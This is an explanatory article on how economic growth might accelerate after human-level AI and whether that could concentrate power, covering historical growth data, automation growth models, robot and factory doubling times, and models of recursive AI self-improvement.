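# Economic growth after human-level AI and the concentration of power

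## Growth rates and concentrated power: the basic ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every economically useful task a person can do. Its arrival would raise the linked questions of how fast an economy could grow once machines can do the work that people do now, and whether such growth would put resources and decisions under the control of one country, one company or a few people. Many economists expect growth to rise modestly at most, while some researchers think output could double every few years. Views on concentration differ just as widely. Some people expect a leader to pull away from everyone else, while others expect trade, copying and politics to keep power spread out.

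### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Economists measure the size of an economy by its output, the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year. The usual measure for a country is gross domestic product (GDP), and the equivalent for the world is gross world product. World output also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income (Davidson, 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). It can therefore grow through increases in population, average income, or both.

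The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, adjusted for inflation. Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate lead to large differences in output over time. At a growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, this is about 70 divided by the percentage.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
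| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years. "Explosive growth" means growth of 30% a year or more, roughly ten times as fast. Davidson illustrates the difference with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also require world output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so that a quick rebound from a disaster does not count.

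Growth at any constant rate, even 30% a year, is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. In superexponential growth the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on. These times never add up to more than 40 years, so output would pass every finite limit within that period. No real economy can do that, but this is why extrapolating long-run growth curves can produce forecasts of infinite output by a finite date.

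### The historical record

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman assembled estimates of world output going back to prehistory. The average growth rates below are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% | 1,800 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1700 | 0.17% | 400 |
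| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 80 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 |

The early rows are rough. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so the estimates multiply a guess at the population by an income close to subsistence, about $400 a year in 1990 prices, and therefore mostly reflect changes in population. Still, it is hard to doubt the broad pattern of near stagnation until about 1700 and strong acceleration afterward.

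The postwar figures should be read with caution for a different reason. They include growth in poorer countries that were catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Growth in countries at the technological frontier has been very steady. In Roodman's figures, output per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts frontier growth per person at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up and some sign of a recent slowdown.

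### Capital, labour and technology

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from a given set of inputs. A common version is

Y = A × K⁰·³ × L⁰·⁷

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour (the number of workers) and A is technology, meaning knowledge of how to turn inputs into output. The exponents vary from study to study, but 0.3 and 0.7 are typical. If capital and labour both double, output doubles. If capital alone grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same, output only doubles, since 10⁰·³ is about 2.

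Davidson illustrates the point with laptops. Giving a billion excellent new laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise output. A second billion would raise it somewhat less. After ten billion, the next billion would make little difference, because a laptop needs somebody to use it and there are only so many people.

Labour is harder to increase than capital or ideas. A society can set aside part of its output to build machines or pay for research, and a new idea is unusually valuable because any number of people can use it at once. But a society can't produce more adult workers on demand. Their supply depends on how many children families had two decades earlier, and on migration, which only moves workers from one place to another.

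This limit was looser for most of history, because extra output fed extra people, and more people came up with more ideas, which raised output again. Several growth economists, including Michael Kremer, think this loop caused the long acceleration in growth. Kremer also compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory implies, though five is a small sample. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier, so extra output made people richer without making them more numerous. Other economists put more weight on a single structural change around the industrial revolution, such as a shift to production methods that needed less land. If they are right, the past gives less reason to expect AI to speed up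 growth.

If an AI system could do a worker's job, investment could increase the amount of labour in the formula, as it now increases the number of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on this one change.

### How explosive growth became a research question

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and extended it until it reached infinity, on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke, and it has now passed. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) points out that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

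Roodman applied the same idea to output, with more careful statistics. At the core of his model is a simple relation:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For any B above 0, output reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman added random shocks to allow for events such as plagues and lucky inventions, then fitted the model to the record since 10,000 BCE. He estimated B at 0.55, which implies that each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated path reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

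He did not take this as a literal forecast, because energy and natural resources are finite. When he added a resource that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that if another acceleration comes, AI is its most plausible cause.

Part of the dispute over how far to trust such a curve is about the old data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel rejected the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to B = 1. Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that whether B equals 1 doesn't matter, since any value above 0 gives superexponential growth. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, judged the data a reasonable but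 ambiguous fit with acceleration.

The recent data are much better, and they are the main evidence against extrapolating, so the year 2047 deserves little weight as a prediction. World output rose about fourteenfold between 1950 and 2019. With B at 0.55, that should have roughly quadrupled the growth rate. Instead the rate fell, from an average of 4.9% a year before 1973 to 3.4% afterwards. Catch-up growth inflates the pre-1973 figure, but growth has not come close to quadrupling from any starting date since 1870. Roodman found the same weakness when he fitted the model only to the data before each date. Output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low since 1990.

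A century of steady growth does not rule out another acceleration. Growth also slowed in the first millennium and later recovered. More importantly, if growth levelled off because output stopped producing more people, the past century is weak evidence about an economy in which output can produce more AI workers.

That possibility was the subject of Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A colleague had estimated that AI capable of driving growth of 20–30% a year was likely before 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gave good reason to dismiss such an estimate and concluded that it did not. Roodman had argued largely from the shape of a curve, while Davidson argued that if AI could replace human workers in most jobs, including scientific research, many standard growth models would imply explosive growth. He gave explosive growth by 2100 a probability of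 at least 10%, and gave at least 25% to a slowdown in which the world economy takes about 50 years to double. The slowdown would happen because a population that stops growing eventually stops supplying more researchers.

### Four kinds of concentration

"Concentration" can refer to one country's share of world output, one company's share, the distribution of ownership among people, or control over government decisions. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a present-day baseline for all four.

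No country accounts for more than about a quarter of world output, and no company accounts for as much as 1%. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion a year, equal to about 0.6% of the $110 trillion world economy. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the money it pays its suppliers, whereas GDP counts only the value each business adds. A company would have to grow enormously relative to the rest of the economy to match a large country's share of world output.

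Wealth is already very unequally distributed. The three richest men together hold around $1 trillion, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. That $1 trillion built up over years, so it is not a share of the world's yearly output of $110 trillion. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and more than two billion live in electoral democracies.

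These measures can change independently. A country might produce most of the world's output while millions of its citizens own shares in the companies that produce it. A small group might seize a government without changing the country's place in the world economy.

The most extreme kind of lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to make complete world domination possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was writing about an AI system, but others apply the term to countries and companies. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry also says that domination may be much harder than destruction.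 A state with nuclear weapons can devastate a rival that it has no means of ruling. The United States produces a quarter of world output but does not have a decisive strategic advantage, so a large economy is not enough by itself.

### Why one answer does not settle the other

A country's share of world output depends on how fast it grows compared with other countries. If every country grew by 30% a year, growth would be explosive but no country's share would change. Cheap AI that spread quickly across borders could lead to something close to this.

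Power can become concentrated without explosive growth. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 5% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2%, reaches half of world output in 38 years. Some routes to concentrated power hardly involve growth and could occur even in a stagnant economy. For example, 80,000 Hours describes a coup in which a few people control a country's military AI systems and no longer need soldiers to obey them.

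Fast growth shortens the time available to respond. If the same country grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in less than five years. Within that time, about one term of an elected government, rivals would have to copy its technology and its own citizens would have to settle who controls the proceeds.

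## How replacing workers with machines could speed growth

An economy with a fixed number of workers cannot grow for long just by adding machines. Suppose its capital is worth three years of output, it saves a quarter of its output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Of every $100 it produces, $25 goes into new capital, but $15 of that only replaces what has worn out. The remaining $10 adds 3.3% to its $300 of capital.

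If the number of workers and their technology stay fixed, each year's added capital raises output by less than the previous year's, while the cost of replacing worn-out capital rises in proportion to the capital stock. Eventually all saving goes into replacement, and growth stops. If capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the production function, the capital stock in this example roughly doubles by then, and output rises by about a quarter. Rich countries have kept growing because new technology has made their workers about 2% more productive every year.

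### When machines can do the work

If machines can do everything that workers do, new capital no longer has to wait for people to operate it. Twice as many factories, with twice as many robots and computers to run them, produce twice as much. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

Here A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, a narrower meaning than "technology" in the earlier formula. The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe it as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. Their survey of the field appeared in revised form in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. If society saves a share s of its output, and a share d of its capital wears out, then

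change in K = s × A × K − d × K

Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of capital. Output grows at the same rate, since it is proportional to capital:

g = sA − d

The size of the capital stock has dropped out, so growth doesn't run down as machines pile up.

| Saving rate (s) | Output per unit of capital (A) | Wear (d) | Growth per year (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 35% | 1/3 | 5% | 6.7% |
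| 100% | 1/3 | 5% | 28.3% |
| 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 35% | 1 | 5% | 30% |

If an economy saves 25% of its output and its capital produces a third of its own value each year, it could automate every job and still grow by only 3.3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now. Growth would no longer depend on new workers or new ideas, but it would not be explosive. Even if people saved everything, growth would fall just short of 30%. For explosive growth at a realistic saving rate, capital would have to produce roughly its own value each year, about three times what it produces in this example.

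Trammell and Korinek nonetheless conclude that fully automating production would greatly accelerate growth under almost any standard assumptions. They expect A to rise because automation would change which inventions are most profitable. While workers are the scarce input, these are usually inventions that make workers more productive. Once machines can replace workers, it is more profitable to invent machines that produce more or cost less. If A started at a third and rose by 2% a year, growth at a saving rate of 25% would reach about 12% after 35 years and 30% after 72. This growth would be superexponential, but it would take a lifetime to become explosive unless A jumped.

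### The price of an artificial worker

Cheap AI labour could cause such a jump. Wages make up most of the cost of producing things, so a machine that supplies labour cheaply is very productive capital.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth depends on this price. They assume that savings can buy either ordinary equipment or AI workers, hold technology constant, and treat wear as negligible. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

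cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000. They obtained it by combining the price of AI chips with an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations per second. The formula also implies a value of A for any given price:

| Cost per AI worker | Output per unit of capital (A) | Growth at 20% saving, ignoring wear |
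|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.3 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 30% |
| $1,500 | 7.5 | 150% |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much computing an AI worker needs. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000. If the brain performs ten times as many computations as his central estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth stays ordinary. But the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, so hardware progress alone would offset that tenfold difference in about eight years. Better software could lower the cost further.

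Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that, without new products, it may be harder to raise output by adding AI workers than by adding people. Doubling the number of people doubles output partly because twice as many consumers want the same things, while AI workers would have to raise output for a fixed number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everybody to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without requiring new technology. They still expect explosive growth to be much harder to achieve if AI does little for research.

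Their $15,000 covers only computing, not the robots needed for physical work. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates the cost of those robots in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses "AGI" for AI that can do cognitive work, and argues that physical work would follow because robots have mainly lacked competent control. With human operators, remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. A humanoid robot needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, so Binder expects mass production to bring its price down to tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour at $30 an hour, would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

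A $30,000 robot would replace about four full-time workers, adding $7,500 per worker to the cost of computing. A $100,000 robot would add $25,000 per worker, enough to matter in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Both figures assume the robot has a person's dexterity and judgement, and no such robot is for sale yet.

Full automation can eventually become profitable even if machine prices don't fall much. Trammell and Korinek point out that if wages keep rising, and a machine that can do all human work is possible at some fixed price, the machine will eventually be cheaper than workers. Progress in AI affects how soon that happens.

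### How fast robots and factories could double

A robot that pays for itself in six weeks cannot copy itself that quickly, because building robots takes a factory, and the factory needs steel, electricity and machine tools. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast this whole system could reproduce.

The estimate uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder combined the 2017 tables for 398 industries with data on the equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same. He then used the mathematician John von Neumann's method to calculate which mix of industries could expand fastest if all output went back into production. The calculation in effect applies g = sA − d, with s equal to 1, to hundreds of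 kinds of capital at once. The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row adds a further obstacle.

| Assumption added | Years to double, plants run as today | Years to double, plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to become useful, buildings 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
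| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

These times are much shorter than an A of one third would suggest, mainly because the fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of capital from today's. Much of today's capital is homes, shops, offices and hospitals, which don't help build factories. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%.

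Consumption slows growth more than any of the physical obstacles. Once it is included, growth is about 26% a year if plants run as they do today, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth, and 38% if they are staffed around the clock. Binder's shorter article calls the effect of a tenfold rise in robot and chip costs insignificant, but in the series that rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, before the later obstacles are added. The headline figure of one doubling a year is best read as a ceiling for 2017 production methods. Binder argues in a later part of the series that production designed for cheap machine labour could grow faster, for example by using cheaper buildings and equipment that don't last as long.

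The existing economy would also need time to change what it produces. The second part of the series assumes that full automation becomes possible overnight and tracks electricity and other utilities, which are slow to expand and necessary for everything else. If half of output is saved and new capital takes an average of half a year to become useful, utilities take 4.3 years to double, growing about 17% a year, and another 2.3 years to double again, growing about 35% a year. Even on these favourable assumptions, growth would not become explosive for several years.

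If investors put 13% of national output each year into a fully automated sector that reinvested everything it made, the whole economy would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would still double in about twelve, because the automated sector would itself double every year or so and soon make up for its small start.

Robots themselves might multiply at a similar pace. The research group Epoch AI found that mature types of robot could double in number every 10 to 16 months, and that factories might produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. In Binder's simulation with plants staffed around the clock, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

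Readers of the series raised two objections to these numbers. The first was that factories for the most advanced chips are unusually hard to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital required, but acknowledged that he had not studied the problem in detail. The second was that there might not be enough demand for all this output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double several times before demand became a problem. After that, continued growth would depend on new wants, or on countries and companies competing to build the most.

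Another difficulty is that Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because goods made entirely by machines would become extremely cheap, so the two measures could diverge. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines, but consumer goods and services still require people. If capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the consumer sector's production function, a machine stock growing by 30% a year would raise consumption by only about 8% a year. A rapidly doubling robot industry would be a historic change, but it would not by itself make the whole economy grow explosively.

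### Hanson's early model

The idea of an automated economy that doubles every year or two predates modern AI. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added computers that could do human jobs to a standard growth model. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, that the population grows by 1.5% a year, and that general technology improves by 1%. Halving every two years means a fall of about 29% over each year, or 35% as a continuously compounded rate, which is the form the model uses. Human labour had an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02, and other capital 0.5. While people do the human jobs, yearly growth in percent is

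(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

When computers can take those jobs, labour's exponent of 0.25 is added to that of computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

At 45% annual growth, compounded continuously, output doubles every 18 months. Growth accelerates because most work comes to depend on an input whose price halves every two years, even though general technology improves no faster than before. Economic growth therefore ends up close to the pace of progress in computing. If people kept a fifth of labour's role, for instance because customers preferred to be served by humans, the doubling time would be 27 months.

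Hanson also cited his own extrapolation of past growth, which predicted that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He noted that computers as powerful as the brain were expected to become cheap at about the same time. Judging by Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 estimate, the hardware forecast was reasonably accurate. The predicted change in growth did not happen, because cheap hardware did not immediately bring software that could do every job. This is stronger evidence against the date than against the model, which describes what happens after machines can do the work.

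### A one-off jump or a lasting rise

Automation can also raise output once without changing how fast it grows afterwards. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which is a lasting change in the growth rate. A large enough level effect could still look like explosive growth for a decade or two.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how large it could be. Suppose machines take over all but a fraction f of tasks and make the automated ones practically free. Output then rises by a factor of

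f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that is further below zero the more the tasks depend on one another. If a tenth of tasks remain and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. A factor of ten comes from moving all the workers into the remaining tenth of tasks. The other factor of ten arises because the automated tasks no longer hold back the rest. This value of ρ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 the inputs need each other.

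The growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A 100-fold rise spread over 17 years is about 31% a year, but over 50 years it is less than 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments. Nobody knows what fraction of tasks would remain, and making the others "practically free" would require far more computing than exists. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips could support about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, assuming software as efficient as the brain. The US workforce is about 165 million. If chip capacity kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, it could support that many virtual researchers in a little over three years.

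Ordinary growth may consist largely of such jumps. In one model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces steady exponential growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with all the improvements in machines over that time. Faster automation could therefore raise growth while there were tasks left to automate. For growth to stay high afterwards, machines would have to build more machines quickly without human labour.

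Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument is that new ideas could make that growth accelerate. Once output can buy workers and researchers as well as machines, doubling every input more than doubles output, because the economy gains better technology as well as twice the productive capacity. They use an estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research in the US economy, which means that doubling cumulative research input raises productivity by about 25%. The growth rate then keeps rising even if doubling all machines and AI workers, without any new ideas, would raise output by only about 60%. They regard this as a relatively strong argument because the same theory explains why growth accelerated in the distant past and levelled off when population growth slowed.

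Land and natural resources would moderate the result. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work and land and resources receive a fixed 5% of income. If technology improves at a constant rate, growth settles at 20 times that rate, compared with about 1.5 times when capital receives a third of income. With technological progress of 1% a year, growth would rise from about 1.5% to 20% a year and stay there, still below the explosive threshold.

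Economic statistics do not yet show such a change beginning. Trammell and Korinek updated a set of tests by the economist William Nordhaus to 2025 and found that capital and labour still complement each other, growth is not speeding up, and information technology's share of the capital stock is not rising rapidly. They also found little sign that machines are driving their own expansion in the supply chains for robots and computers. These results are evidence against explosive growth having already begun, but much weaker evidence about what would follow full automation, because a self-reproducing machine sector could double several times before it noticeably affected national output.

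## How automated research could make growth accelerate

In a fully automated economy, growth speeds up as machines become more productive. But if their productivity improves by only 2% a year, growth takes a lifetime to become explosive. AI could shorten that time by doing research. Better AI would do more research, which would produce better AI, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now usually call it recursive self-improvement.

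The loop may not accelerate, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required a growing research effort, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Progress speeds up only if AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

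### A formula for the research loop

Economists often write the growth rate of a technology as

growth rate = c × Rᵃ ÷ Aᵇ

Here A is the level of the technology, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent a is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, then once a technology has become four times as good, the same research effort improves it half as fast. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of model in 1995. In his model, a fixed number of human researchers produces slower and slower growth.

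Now suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. If A is the efficiency of the software, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. R then rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate = c × Aᵃ⁻ᵇ

The ratio a ÷ b, called the returns to research, is the number of times the technology's performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the US economy is only 0.32, so their argument for accelerating growth also depends on spending output on more machines and AI workers.

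The table shows how much a small difference in the exponents matters. In each column, software efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every six months.

| Years | a = 0.75, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.5, b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 113 | 16 | 8.2 |
| 2.5 | 3,100 | 32 | 12 |
| 2.8 | 1.3 million | 49 | 15 |

With a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. The first takes five and a half months and the tenth about five weeks. The starting growth rate is ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or 1.39 a year, and the formula reaches infinity after

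1 ÷ (0.25 × 1.39) = 2.9 years

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than two and a half years. But software still becomes 16 times as efficient in the 2.9 years that the other version takes to reach infinity, so even a slowing loop can bring rapid change at first.

### What an infinity in the formula means

No real software becomes infinitely efficient, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to. If the formula predicts infinite efficiency by some date, then something it leaves out, such as a limit on how good algorithms can get, must hold progress below the prediction before that date. Until that happens, the formula may still describe progress well.

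The date of the infinity is more useful the further away the limit is. If software could become a million times as efficient, the accelerating example would reach that limit after 2.8 years, just before the infinity. If software could become only a hundred times as efficient, progress would stop before the end of the second year, and the date would mean very little.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, this time is infinite, but its score on those tasks has only risen to 100%, and it could still be bad at other tasks.

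The formula above also concerns efficiency rather than intelligence. A doubling means that the same chips can run twice as many AI workers, or the same number twice as fast. Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound on progress, because AI could also use its research time to make itself more intelligent. But he points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself, partly because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence.

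### How large the returns to research are

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to determine whether a exceeds b for software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

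According to one argument, soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies could run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately become much faster. Whether it would then keep accelerating can be estimated by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If software efficiency has doubled more often than research effort, returns to research are above 1, which suggests that progress would keep accelerating.

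Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports estimates of returns from such comparisons by the research group Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem solvers. These figures cover only doing the same task with less computing, so counting new abilities would raise them. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would limit how many they could run, which would lower returns. Allowing for both, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden put the returns for AI software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson give a range of 0.5 to 2.

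Eth and Davidson conclude that the loop probably overcomes diminishing returns. The evidence supports this only weakly, because both ranges extend well above and below 1 and are based largely on older and simpler kinds of software.

They also consider two practical obstacles, the shortage of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system. They reply that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If that continued, the research cycle could shorten as AI improved, and AI might become dramatically more capable within months.

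AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Forethought estimates how likely each of three feedback loops is to sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has taken over the work.

| Loop | What AI does | Estimated returns | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training and data | Around 1 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | About 4 | 65% |
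| Chip production | Builds more chip factories, using robots | Above 1 | 80% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from historical returns of about 5 on all hardware research spending. Forethought reduces this to 3 to count only the contribution of researchers' thinking. It then doubles the figure to 6, because better chips also let companies train more capable AI, and lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. The odds are only 65% despite these high returns, because the current kind of chip may be close to its physical limits.

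Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to make growth accelerate because its returns start at about 1. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots raises returns above 1. But building factories takes much longer than writing software, so this loop is likely to be the slowest.

Several loops together can accelerate even if none would alone. In Forethought's simple model, their returns add up. The estimated chance of acceleration rises to 75% for software and chip technology together, and to 90% for all three loops. These percentages don't account for regulation or other decisions to slow things down. They are rough judgements by a few researchers, who described their note as a draft for feedback.

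### Research fields that improve one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues generalize this idea in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, the economy has a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Ideas get harder to find in every sector, but automation can offset this through a technological loop, in which the sectors improve one another, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

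A small example shows how the technological loop works. Take the slowing case from before, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, and suppose these exponents apply to both AI software and chips. The amount of research that AI can do is now software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If both improve at the same pace, each doubling of the two quadruples the research, so R is proportional to A². The growth rate of each technology is then proportional to

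(A²)⁰·⁵ ÷ A⁰·⁷⁵ = A⁰·²⁵

This is the accelerating case, in which growth that starts with a six-month doubling time reaches infinity in 2.9 years. Each technology has returns of 0.67, so its progress would slow down on its own, but their combined returns are 1.33. The example assumes that better chips replace old ones immediately, which is impossible in practice.

Money can have the same effect as a second technology. If each doubling of software efficiency brings in enough revenue to double the number of chips, research again quadruples and progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could happen inside a single AI company long before it shows up in national output. They add that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that investors rather than customers currently fund most of their spending. For now, this feedback loop therefore depends partly on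 how much investors expect AI to earn.

The general condition for explosive growth applies to any number of sectors. It uses a table showing how much a 1% rise in each technology, or in each stock of equipment or data, increases the yearly additions to every other. The table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number, measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. Growth keeps accelerating if this number is above 1. In the example, it is 0.75 for software alone and 1.25 for software and chips together.

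Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When they fully automated software research and automated only 5% of research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. The result suggests that humans could still do most research outside software without preventing explosive growth. Weak links, the tasks that output cannot do without, do not change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This condition matters because the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, and the pace of further automation is unknown.

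### The time each generation takes

The formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, so that every gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test an improved AI system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite, however fast the improvements grow. If the accelerating formula is applied in three-month steps, software becomes about 150 times as efficient in 2.75 years, compared with about 200,000 times in the continuous version. The stepped version takes more than four years to get that far, although its growth is still superexponential.

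A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. This happens if each generation takes half as long as the last, but not if they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because that total grows without limit. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop with halving times in 1985. He imagined AI researchers running on computers whose speed they doubled in two years. Working twice as fast, they would achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so the computers' speed would become infinite after four years.

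Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero in practice. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, but those changes alone would soon stop producing gains. Improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson's shorter training runs would therefore speed up the loop for a while, until they reached a minimum length.

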